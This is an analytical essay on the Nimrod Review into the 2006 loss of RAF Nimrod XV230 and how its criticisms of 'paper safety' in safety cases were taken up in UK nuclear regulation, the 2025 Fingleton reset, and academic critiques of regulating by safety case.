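# Influence of the Nimrod review on safety regulation outside UK military aviation

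## The Nimrod review and how its influence can be traced

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan in September 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a High Court judge, conducted the inquiry from 2007 to 2009 at the request of the Secretary of State for Defence, and Parliament received the report on 28 October 2009. Most of it concerns airworthiness in the British armed forces, meaning how the Ministry of Defence (MOD) satisfies itself that an aircraft is fit to fly. People who regulate or design other things, including reactors, hospitals, tall buildings and now AI systems, have taken an interest in it mainly because XV230's safety case, a written argument that the aircraft was safe, was wrong in ways that a visit to the aircraft would have exposed.

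Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington pointed out that Haddon-Cave worked on MOD premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but thought that his conclusions and his naming of the incompetent settled any doubt about his independence. Haddon-Cave blamed ten individuals as well as three organisations. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, an encyclopedia entry for aviation-safety staff, shows that this is unusual in aviation, because investigators of civil accidents work under Annex 13 of the international aviation convention and do not assign blame.

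XV230 was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was over Helmand Province, supporting NATO and Afghan troops. Haddon-Cave (2013) described the sequence of events in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of finishing air-to-air refuelling, the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, one of them for fire in the bomb bay. They carried out their drills, sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. Fuel had escaped into a compartment of the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The crew could not reach the area, and it had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

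### Safety cases and the ALARP test

The author of a safety case argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator that the MOD set up after the review, gives a similar definition in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. The argument has a general claim at the top, which for an aircraft is usually that it is safe to operate and that its crews operate it safely. Narrower claims support this one, such as that the aircrew are competent for their tasks, and each of these rests on evidence such as test results, training records or data on faults in service.

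The manual draws heavily on Tim Kelly of the University of York, who insisted that both argument and evidence are necessary. An argument is unfounded without evidence, and readers need the argument to see why the evidence should amount to safety. Kelly also held that a safety argument must specify the context of use. If the operator gives an old aircraft a new role, the original argument may no longer hold.

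A British safety case has to show that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not that it is zero. Whoever controls the risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. For example, a modification that costs £1 million and would prevent harm worth £900,000 fails an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but the ALARP test would still require it because the cost is only slightly larger than the gain. MOD policy now adds that the remaining risk must be tolerable, and it assigns both judgements to a duty holder, the person or organisation formally responsible for controlling the risk. The test is easy to misunderstand. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner who investigated the 14 deaths had done so when he recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete.

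### How the Nimrod Safety Case failed

Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod fleet had by then been flying for more than thirty years, so its safety case was retrospective. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary chapter, which sets out who did what on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD office responsible for supporting the fleet, managed the project and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

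BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". A hazard could be both, so the two shares cannot be added together. For many of them, the company only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the job was complete. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how much they had left undone. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

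The project team could have caught this by reading the reports it had paid for. Instead it gave the management of the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, did not read the reports carefully, and signed the work off. Later advocates of outside review most need to know about QinetiQ's part. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports. Nor had the project team properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. The Nimrod Safety Case therefore had independent scrutiny only in the sense that an outside firm held the title and gave its approval.

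The hazard that destroyed XV230 was listed as H73. It concerned the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool. BAE Systems handed H73 over as both "Open" and "Unclassified". The project team, which then had to assess it, classed it as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later gave evidence that an explosion in that bay had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grading would have led to further action.

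The low grading rested on a description of some other, better aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority has compared the claims in the safety case with the facts:

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft itself |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply an additional air-conditioning system |
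| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had one a fortnight by 2006 |

Any Nimrod flight engineer could have corrected the second row, and any fuel-system mechanic the fourth row. But the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss were not involved in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. According to Haddon-Cave, the people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for three decades, and treated the task as paperwork.

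Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling. In his account, fuel left a relief valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again through joints further aft. He considered a leaking coupling the next most likely source. If he was right about the overflow, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no component failed. In that case, ordinary maintenance would not have revealed the danger, because nothing was broken. Finding it required somebody to examine the design as a whole, which a safety case is supposed to ensure. That design included a duct from about 1969, an addition to the duct from about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989.

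This is the basis for Haddon-Cave's firmest claim, that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The claim assumes that competent people would have found the hazard, which seems well supported. It also assumes that the MOD would have acted on the finding, during years when, on his own evidence, its logistics organisation was under heavy pressure to cut its output costs by a fifth. The MOD probably would have acted on a catastrophic fire risk, but that is a judgement about what people would have done.

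Haddon-Cave has since told a simplified version of the story to audiences outside defence. In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he described a safety case "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer and signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. According to the review's summary, there was more than one handover meeting and, more importantly, the MOD handled the third phase itself. The MOD's team, not a contractor, finally labelled the fatal hazard tolerable. The review therefore does not support the lesson, which listeners could draw from the speech, that in-house work is safe.

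### Four ideas that could travel

Four of the review's ideas can be understood without any knowledge of aircraft. The best known is paper safety, Haddon-Cave's term for producing safety documents at the expense of finding and reducing real hazards. He counted a dozen such shortcomings in military safety cases. He thought these documents wasted money and, more seriously, had become dangerous, because people who have a thick report declaring a system safe have a reason to stop looking for hazards.

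He also wanted the people who run a system to own the argument for its safety. He recommended bringing safety cases back in-house from industry and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing and updating them. "Ownership by operators" is a fair but simplified label for this, because his recommendations gave formal ownership of each case to the regulator. The MAA later gave it to the duty holders who operate the aircraft.

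The regulator was to set policy and rules, audit, and enforce independently of those who run the system. Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had displaced airworthiness inside a single organisation between 1998 and 2006, and that nobody outside the chain of command was in a position to object. Independence here means separation from the people who operate and pay for the aircraft; the MAA remains part of the MOD.

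Finally, he proposed replacing the safety case with a "risk case", meant to show how people manage risks without assuming safety. It was to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite (SHAPED). The government rejected the new name.

### What others had said before

Haddon-Cave acknowledged that little of this was new in 2009. Eight years earlier Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had reported on the rail collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, and his witnesses described the same problems in the railways. Cullen noted a tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic. An assistant chief inspector of railways told him that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". A consultancy that Cullen had commissioned reported that employees who help to produce a safety case feel it is theirs and are more committed to it. A former inspector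 complained that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

In January 2008, while Haddon-Cave was still working on his review, Kelly published "Are Safety Cases Working?", a short article in a safety engineers' newsletter that lists seven traps. A prominent one is treating the document as the goal. Haddon-Cave thought the article should be compulsory reading. Within the RAF, Sir Clive Loader, the head of Air Command, had already made the point about operators. He wrote in November 2007 that any review of the Nimrod Safety Case must involve air and ground crews, since they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

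The review's influence is hard to trace because the same criticism could come from several sources. A regulator who warns today against long, consultant-written safety cases may have got the idea from Haddon-Cave, Cullen or Kelly, or from their own experience of reading them.

Britain's offshore oil safety regime predates the Nimrod review, so the resemblance between their ideas is not evidence that the review influenced it. British rules require the operator of an offshore installation to make the case for its safety. The thinking behind them comes from Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform, where explosion and fire killed 167 people in July 1988. Cullen held that safety is a matter for "those who are directly affected by the implications of failure", and that the safety case is the operator's way of demonstrating safety to itself, within a continuing dialogue with a regulator.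 These views would fit comfortably into the Nimrod review, but the regulations that followed Cullen's inquiry date from 1992, seventeen years earlier. Any influence ran from oil to aircraft. Speaking to the oil and gas industry in 2013, Haddon-Cave acknowledged that his own thinking owed a huge debt to Cullen.

### Citation, adoption and effect

It helps to separate three grades of influence, because each needs different evidence and writers on safety often slide from one to the next.

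Citation means that a text names the review, and the text itself is sufficient proof. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's retelling of the Nimrod story for oil engineers is a citation, and so is a slide about XV230 in a training course. Haddon-Cave's speeches to the oil and nuclear industries belong near this grade. They show that people in those industries could have learned from him, which is a good reason to look for further influence, but they are not evidence of it.

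Adoption means that a body changes a rule or a practice because of the review. Showing this requires the rule before and after, with dates, and a record connecting the change to the review, such as a government response, a consultation paper or a statement by the officials who drafted the text. The MOD's own response is the benchmark. The Military Aviation Authority (2014) reports that on 16 December 2009 the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, and that the new authority came into being on 1 April 2010. On the day of the government's announcement, Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the planned authority, the new structure of duty holders and a new approach to safety cases. The review and the resulting change are therefore both on record within six months. Few bodies outside British military aviation have left such a record. Without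 one, a change that only resembles Haddon-Cave's advice counts as a likeness, as the offshore regulations do.

Effect means that the change alters safety outcomes. This is by far the hardest to establish, even for the MOD, where much of the practice stayed the same after the rule changed. The MAA, which was created because of the review, recognised that safety cases were still too often stores of evidence with no argument to connect it, and commissioned a study from Niteworks, a partnership of the MOD, industry and academia. Niteworks delivered its final report in October 2016.

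Accident records are limited evidence of whether a reform worked, because disasters of this kind are rare. XV230 flew for almost 37 years before it caught fire. If a fleet suffers one such loss every 37 years on average, at a constant rate, the chance of none in the next ten years without any reform is e^(−10/37), or about 76%. A decade without a loss is therefore likely even if a reform did nothing, and treating it as proof of success would repeat the reasoning behind the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Better evidence would be how many serious hazards people find, how many they close and how quickly, and whether an auditor who opens up the machine finds what the safety case describes.

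## Paper safety in the guidance of civil regulators

Of the review's four ideas, paper safety is the easiest to trace in civil regulation, and most of the evidence comes from the nuclear industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Great Britain's civil nuclear sites, has included Haddon-Cave's criticisms of safety cases in its guidance to inspectors for about ten years. It rewrote that guidance in June 2026, after a government-commissioned review called for shorter and simpler safety cases. Whether shorter cases would be less prone to paper safety depends on what the term means.

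### What paper safety is

In his 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave warned that a safety case can become a "comfort blanket". Paper safety therefore involves two faults. People give a document the effort they should put into finding and removing hazards, and they then let the document reassure them.

A safety case can be long without being paper safety. A nuclear site may need a hierarchy of documents, with a readable summary on top and calculations, test results and design details underneath. A two-page case would still be paper safety if its author had never seen the plant. Length is better understood as a symptom of paper safety, because people rarely read a very long document and can easily overlook the main hazards in it.

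Paper safety can arise without fraud. A safety case is fraudulent only if somebody knows that it is false and wants others to believe it. Most of the people who wrote the Nimrod Safety Case seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe. Paper safety and fraud can also occur together. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems' representatives deliberately kept quiet about how much work remained. But even if they had been candid, the safety case would still have described fire protection that the aircraft did not have.

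An honest safety case can be wrong. Engineers may examine a system carefully, test their assumptions and still miss a hazard because nobody yet understands the physics behind it. After an accident their work will look much like paper safety, and readers cannot tell the two apart from the accident alone. It is more useful to ask whether the engineers checked their claims against the system and with the people who run it, and whether anything they found could have led them to conclude that it was unsafe. The Nimrod Safety Case fails on both counts.

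### How safety cases go wrong

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases and endorsed the seven traps in Kelly's article. The two lists overlap a good deal, and they are easier to follow if the faults are grouped by when they arise: when people write the case, when they choose what to argue, when others check it, or when people are supposed to use it.

Much of the trouble starts with the choice of author. Haddon-Cave objected to routine outsourcing, in which consultants who may never have visited the aircraft write its safety case in a back office. He thought that much of the bureaucratic length served to justify the consultants' invoices, and the cost could be out of all proportion to the risk. Outside authors also lack the knowledge of operators and maintainers, whose absence from the work is itself a shortcoming. If the client only wants to comply with a rule, the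 work becomes mechanical. Haddon-Cave reported that secretaries in consultancies had prepared some safety cases, and that such documents tended to give customers the answer they wanted. Kelly called the underlying attitude the "document-centric view" and considered it the biggest of his traps, because people who hold it aim to finish a document rather than construct a compelling argument.

Haddon-Cave's most important criticism of the argument itself is that safety cases are self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to show that a system is safe and do not ask what could make it unsafe. With old aircraft, this leads them to dig through decades of design papers, which he called archaeology, and to describe the aircraft as designed, ignoring the effects of age. They also give trivial and catastrophic hazards the same attention, so readers cannot "see the wood for the trees".

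Kelly's traps are subtler forms of paper safety. An "apologetic" safety case explains away a known defect because redesigning the system would cost too much or embarrass somebody. An "approximation to the truth" claims that the team has acceptably mitigated every hazard, but refers the reader to a hazard log that does not fully support this claim. A "prescriptive" safety case provides routine detail that looks impressive but does not amount to an argument.

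Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid proposed a different approach for systems already in service, and Haddon-Cave shared their view. They thought it counterproductive to reconstruct a safety case that should have been written decades earlier. Instead, they wanted safety case authors to start from the operational end, where the risks arise, argue that the risks are being controlled rather than that the system is safe, and say where more work is needed. Having to list where control is inadequate makes it much harder for an author to start by assuming that all is well.

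Checking often fails because auditors examine how a safety case was produced and not its substance. An auditor can confirm that every form is signed without finding out whether a fuel pipe leaks. Kelly added that building an argument and attacking one are different skills, and that organisations often lack people with the second. He also warned of the "illusion of pictures", in which people who make or read complicated diagrams become overconfident.

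The remaining faults concern how safety cases are used. Some are written in language that the people who need them cannot understand. Others sit on a shelf, or in a database that front-line staff cannot access. The Nimrod Safety Case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems' site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

No single remedy deals with all of these shortcomings. For example, if the work is brought in-house, the new author can still assume that the system is safe, as the MOD's own project team did. The lists are also limited as evidence, because Haddon-Cave presented the shortcomings he listed as general faults of military safety cases but had investigated only one aircraft's safety case in depth.

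### Haddon-Cave's warning about diagrams

Many safety engineers present their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the claims, reasoning and evidence of a safety case as a branching diagram, with the main claim at the top. Haddon-Cave warned the nuclear industry that these diagrams can become too complex, and said he had seen some that were yards long. He also warned that they can become self-fulfilling, because the main claim is that the system is safe and everything beneath it has to support that claim.

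When he made the second point, he called the method "fault-tree analysis". That is a different technique, but the difference helps to explain his worry. A fault-tree analyst starts with a failure, such as a fire in the bomb bay, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A GSN diagram starts with the claim that the system is safe and works down to the evidence for it, so someone who draws only the GSN diagram may never have to think about how the fire could start.

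A diagram can expose a weak argument, because a claim with no evidence under it is easier to spot on one clear page than in two hundred pages of prose. Treating a finished diagram as proof seems to be a greater danger than the notation itself. ONR now takes roughly this position, in that it prescribes no notation and tells inspectors to look for logical argument and evidence, whatever the format.

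Haddon-Cave told his audience that safety cases were "invaluable" and here to stay, provided that people used them as an aid to thinking. He wanted their workings to be visible from the outside, like the pipes and ducts of the Pompidou Centre in Paris.

### What ONR reproduced, changed and left out

The nuclear regulator, ONR, had taken up the Nimrod lessons by July 2016, about eleven months before Haddon-Cave gave this speech. Its 2019 guidance on inspecting safety documentation cites a July 2016 version of another guide, TAG-051, for the main lessons from Nimrod.

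TAG-051 was a technical assessment guide, which advised inspectors on how to judge a site operator's submissions. Such guides are not law, but operators read them to learn what ONR expects. The last edition, ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), had one appendix on problems that ONR had encountered in nuclear safety cases and another that reproduced Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings and Kelly's seven traps. ONR remarked that the Nimrod findings agreed with some of its own experience.

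In June 2026 ONR replaced TAG-051 and a separate guide on periodic safety reviews with TAG-001, *Safety cases*. The new guide still has a Nimrod appendix with all nineteen items, but ONR edited the wording.

| Subject | TAG-051 (2022) | TAG-001 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the twelve shortcomings | "common to safety cases" | Common to poor safety cases like the Nimrod one |
| Form of each shortcoming | A general statement: safety cases are too long | A description of a type: safety cases that are too long |
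| Outsourcing | Names MOD project teams as the customers; mentions "bumpf" and outsized GSN charts | Refers to owners in general; omits the "bumpf" and the charts |
| Audits | Adds a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors chase paper trails | Omits the complaint |
| Diagrams | Adds that some GSN diagrams cover a wall and that GSN seems to have become an end in itself | Keeps Kelly's warning; omits the addition |
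| Haddon-Cave's recommendations | Encourages inspectors to read the relevant chapters | Also states that relevant recommendations have informed the guide |

Most of these edits only shorten the text or remove military detail, but the change of scope matters more. Haddon-Cave thought that a whole regime of safety cases had lost its way, and TAG-051 kept that accusation. In TAG-001, the same sentences describe the features of a bad safety case. This is fairer to nuclear operators, whom Haddon-Cave had not investigated, but it also makes it easier for readers to conclude that the problem is somebody else's. ONR counters this by telling readers that the review has major relevance for the nuclear industry and for ONR itself.

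In its new statement about recommendations, ONR acknowledges in writing that the review affected its guidance. This helps in tracing the review's influence, but ONR does not say which recommendations it means.

It cannot mean the whole proposal to replace safety cases with risk cases, because neither appendix includes the new name, the six SHAPED principles or Haddon-Cave's shorter definition. ONR gives no reason for leaving these out, but two obstacles are clear. The standard conditions of a nuclear site licence require a "safety case" by that name. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own each risk case, whereas nuclear law gives the main responsibility for safety to the licence holder, who cannot delegate it. ONR does ask for succinct language, proportionate detail and easy access, which overlaps with SHAPED, but without a statement from ONR, the overlap does not show that these requirements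 came from Haddon-Cave.

ONR also made a small slip in the rewriting. In TAG-051, it reminded inspectors that a documented safety case is not an end in itself. The corresponding sentence in TAG-001 states that safety cases "are not a means to an end", but then that they exist to deliver safety. ONR presumably intended the original meaning.

### From an appendix to an inspector's questions

ONR's other guide, *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), made more practical use of Nimrod by giving inspectors a question to ask. Licence Condition 14 requires a site operator to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, so an inspection under it examines how the organisation works as well as what it has written. The guide described how the MOD had appeared to have a robust process, including independent assessment, but an assumption of safety had undermined it. ONR told inspectors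 to establish whether each operator had reviewed and strengthened its own process in the light of Nimrod, and included the question in the checklist for planning inspections.

The same guide set out ONR's concept of "Right First Time" safety cases. If ONR finds a serious fault in a safety case that has passed all of the operator's internal checks, the operator should fix those checks as well as the document. ONR based the concept mainly on its own assessment principles. From its account, ONR appears to have used the Nimrod lessons only to test the concept, and it concluded that the concept covered the main weaknesses.

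Some of ONR's advice would have suited the Nimrod project well. Inspectors were told to be suspicious if an operator's independent reviewers kept finding serious problems, since the earlier steps must then be failing. ONR also warned about pressures that can weaken every check at once, such as short deadlines, commercial targets and incentive schemes. It called these "common cause failures", a term engineers normally use for a single event that disables several safety systems. It compared skipping a step in the process with defeating a safety interlock because it slows progress. ONR also suggested asking whether managers would delay a programme if its safety case ran into trouble.

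TAG-001 deals with the content of safety cases, and four of its instructions correspond closely to Haddon-Cave's complaints.

ONR expects the operator to understand the safety case, including its assumptions and the limits it sets on operation. Haddon-Cave wanted to end outsourcing, but ONR still allows contractors to do the work if the operator has enough technical skill to understand it and act on it. This seems a reasonable adaptation, given that the MOD's in-house team mishandled the fatal hazard, but it relies on inspectors being able to tell whether the operator understands the safety case or has only signed it.

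ONR requires operators and maintainers to take part in preparing the safety case, so that it reflects "operational needs and reality". The 2019 guide added the question of whether users had tried out the finished document. It also recommended aids such as a picture of the plant showing its main safety features.

Authors must identify weaknesses in the design or the argument and explain what they are doing about them. ONR's symptoms of a poor case include a "good news culture" and deferring problems to an action plan with uncertain dates. BAE Systems' vague recommendations for further work on open hazards would fit that description. TAG-051 had advised people to assume that a plant is unsafe until somebody proves it safe.

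ONR warns against language that users cannot follow and against sets of documents that do not work together. In 2019 it explained that the second problem arises because operators tend to approve safety documents one at a time and may have nobody responsible for checking that the complete case makes sense.

Not all of these instructions can be attributed to the Nimrod review, because ONR also drew on its own inspections, on international nuclear standards and on Lord Cullen, whom it quotes in both assessment guides. ONR has documented the review's influence only in the appendix, the instruction to ask operators about Nimrod and the general acknowledgement in TAG-001. There is even less evidence of practical effect. ONR reported that it had applied the Right First Time concept with a number of operators, but did not say in the guide what had changed as a result.

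TAG-001 has one new expectation, which is that operators disclose any safety-significant use of artificial intelligence in a safety case, for example to draft text or compile arguments, and make sure the material is suitable. Haddon-Cave's complaint about mechanical, formulaic documents applies here because software that writes fluent text removes most of the effort that used to limit how much paper people produced. Disclosure helps readers know what to check, but it does not show that anyone has looked at the plant.

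ONR has shortened its inspection guide, *LC 14*. The January 2026 edition mentions Nimrod once, as an example of an outside review from which operators should learn. ONR removed the Right First Time annex, the passage on common cause failures and the suggestion of user tests. Inspectors should still check that operators and maintainers are involved. ONR described the revision as minor, with no major change of intent. That may be right, but an inspector who reads only this edition will not learn what went wrong with the Nimrod.

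Haddon-Cave's account documents the influence of civil aviation, rail and offshore oil on the review. He acknowledged help from the Civil Aviation Authority and from the Health and Safety Executive, which at the time included the nuclear inspectorate, and he supported several of his criticisms with evidence about the railways. Similar advice in guidance from those sectors' regulators would therefore not show that the review had influenced them, unless the guidance explicitly cited the review, as ONR's does.

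### The reset of nuclear safety cases

In February 2025 the Prime Minister announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, which aimed to deliver projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. Its leader, John Fingleton, argued in his November report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and that regulation was central to the decline. He recommended a "reset" of safety cases to make them shorter and simpler and return them to their original purpose as documents that operators use to run their plants. He wanted the people closest to the hazards to lead the removal of unnecessary checks, and regulators to challenge complexity.

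This sounds much like Haddon-Cave. Fingleton even objects to safety cases as a "paper exercise for regulatory approval". However, he does not mention Nimrod where he makes the recommendation. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, ONR's announcement of TAG-001, does not mention Nimrod either, and presents the new guide as a response to Fingleton's review. The connection to Nimrod comes from the appendix, which ONR decided to keep.

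If Fingleton's diagnosis is right, that appendix seems to have had limited effect. By 2025 ONR had been warning its inspectors about bureaucratic, compliance-driven safety cases for about nine years, and the industry was apparently still writing them.

There is a good safety argument for the reset. People are more likely to read a shorter safety case and to notice the main hazards in it. An operator who writes for the regulator may learn what the regulator wants to hear but little about the plant. Time that engineers spend on trivial risks is also time they can't spend on serious ones. Fingleton says he does not intend to weaken nuclear safety and expects simpler processes to improve it.

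But much of Fingleton's report describes operators who buy more safety than the risk justifies, whereas Haddon-Cave found a document that claimed more safety than the aircraft had. In one of Fingleton's examples, developers added expensive air filters to a reactor design, cutting emissions by what he puts at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The filters would be real equipment, so even if they are unjustified, they are not paper safety.

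Fingleton's criticism of ONR's radiation targets shows the difference most clearly. British guidance treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. On the standard model, each sievert adds 5% to a person's risk of death. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ONR uses as the level below which its inspectors need not press for more. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, so the target is about 135 times smaller. Fingleton considers this far too strict. Defenders reply that the target only marks the point at which inspectors can stop. Fingleton wants the government to define tolerable risk itself, and risks at or below the broadly acceptable level to count as ALARP unless there are compelling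 reasons to the contrary. This would change the standard that a safety case has to meet, and Haddon-Cave's objections to paper do not help to decide whether that is wise.

The two reviews come closest to contradicting each other on how work should be checked. Defence nuclear programmes use "three lines of defence": the people who do the work, an oversight function, and independent assurance. Fingleton complains that the second and third lines repeat the first line's technical review, partly because they undervalue the controls within Rolls-Royce, the technical authority. He wants the first line to do most of the technical review, the second to check the process and assess selected high-risk areas, and the third to confirm that management arrangements work. The regulator would be separate from all three lines.

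Yet one of Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings is that auditors check process and not substance. On the Nimrod, nobody outside the teams that wrote the safety case repeated their technical work, and QinetiQ approved the safety case without reading it. Selecting high-risk areas for review might not have helped either, because reviewers who relied on the project team's gradings would have passed over the fatal hazard, which the team had called tolerable. In Fingleton's defence, three groups reading the same file may each assume that another has been careful, and one reviewer who goes to look at the machine could achieve more than all of them. His scheme could work if reviewers choose their targets independently of the first line's assessment, but he does not require this.

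The motive for the reset is another reason for caution. Haddon-Cave counted funding cuts and organisational upheaval at the MOD among the seven steps that led to the loss of XV230, and ONR used to warn inspectors that commercial and schedule pressure can weaken every check at once. Fingleton wants boards to concentrate on "faster and more economical outcomes while maintaining safety". Operators could use the time saved on documents to inspect plant, which would apply the Nimrod lesson, but they could equally use it to shorten the schedule. The recommendation sets a goal for document length but not for the number of hazards found or removed.

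So far ONR has been moderate in carrying out the reset. It states that TAG-001 makes no fundamental change to the standards it expects, apart from the new guidance on artificial intelligence. The guide is longer than TAG-051, at about 44 pages against 39, though it also covers periodic reviews.

The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which stand above these guides, contains a potentially more consequential change. The existing principle is that the process for producing a safety case should be commensurate with the hazard, meaning the harm that the plant could do. The draft would make the process commensurate with the nuclear safety risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is. This would save work on unlikely events, but somebody has to estimate the likelihood first, and on the Nimrod that estimate was the mistake. The team graded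 an explosion as improbable, so a process scaled to the risk as they saw it would have given the hazard less scrutiny. The draft does allow inspectors to concentrate on the hazard where it is high or where knowledge of the risk is uncertain. ONR's January 2026 inspection guide is firmer, requiring operators to base the amount of review a safety document needs on the potential hazard and not on the "considered risk".

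## Whether Nimrod is evidence against regulating by safety case

ONR took the Nimrod review as a reason to demand better safety cases from nuclear operators. A more radical reading is that regulators should not rely on safety cases at all. In outline, the argument is:

1. XV230 had a safety case.
2. The safety case passed every check and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.
3. It missed the hazard because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find only evidence that it is.
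4. Regulators should therefore not rely on arguments of this kind.

Nobody disputes that the aircraft had a safety case. It listed the hazard as H73, and the MOD's project team then graded the hazard as tolerable, so it is not quite accurate to say that the safety case missed it. Most of the disagreement is about why the team graded it that way, and whether one accident is enough to condemn regulation by safety case.

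The critic most closely associated with this argument is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, and calls the wider family "assurance cases". Peter Wilkinson helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case regime in the 1990s and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator. In a detailed reply, *Review of Leveson Paper*, he complained that she gave much more space to Nimrod than to researchers who had found benefits in safety cases. He also pointed out that she had not set out to show that safety cases are useless, and he thought most of her recommendations sensible. If he read her correctly, the four-step argument goes further than she did.

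*Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, from the MIT Energy Initiative at Leveson's university, uses Nimrod as its example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. It claims that the official report treated the use of safety cases as one of the main causes of the loss of XV230. This is not quite what Haddon-Cave found. The sixth of his seven steps to the loss was the outsourcing of one safety case, which missed obvious risks. He blamed that bad safety case rather than the use of safety cases. A safety case that misses a hazard does not create the hazard, but it may contribute to an accident by giving people false confidence that the system is safe.

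The other prominent American critic is Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland. Her paper *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) is about whether the United States should adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. She took her definition of a safety case from an author at the MOD, but her draft of January 2011 does not mention Nimrod. Her objections concern oil and do not depend on the crash of XV230.

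### What one crash can show

The Nimrod Safety Case is valuable evidence of how safety cases fail, but very weak evidence of how often they do. A single accident gives no failure rate, since nobody knows how many comparable safety cases were sound. The way this one was selected weakens the evidence further. Suppose that a poor safety case regime misses a fatal design hazard half the time and a good one misses it one time in twenty. If a regulator picked a system with such a hazard at random and found that its safety case had missed it, the miss would favour a poor regime over a good one by ten to one. But Haddon-Cave studied the Nimrod's safety case because the aircraft had already exploded. When a design hazard that nobody removed has destroyed an aircraft, its safety case will almost certainly have missed or misjudged that hazard, whether the regime is good or bad.

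If the accident is evidence against safety cases, it is also evidence against the methods they replaced. The dangerous combination of hot duct and refuelling equipment was complete by about 1989, but safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft only in 2002. So the MOD's older ways of assuring airworthiness had failed to remove the hazard for more than a decade.

Critics have a stronger argument if they compare the safety case with a fixed rule. A rule requiring fire detection and suppression in every compartment where fuel can reach a hot pipe would have condemned the fatal zone, which had neither. An inspector could have applied it without judging an argument. Steinzor proposed something similar for oil rigs: the government would mandate the best available "failsafe" technology and make sure that workers know how to use it. Such a rule helps only if the people who write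 it foresee the general type of danger, which is not difficult for fuel and hot pipes. The inspector must also look at the machine itself. The Nimrod's documents wrongly recorded that the zone had fire protection, so an inspector who relied on them would have passed it.

Haddon-Cave regarded the safety case as the best opportunity anyone had to catch the flaw, and blamed the people who wasted it. This suggests that a sound idea was badly carried out. But it is the judgement of someone committed to safety cases, who later told a nuclear industry audience that they were "invaluable".

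### Whether arguing for safety misleads people

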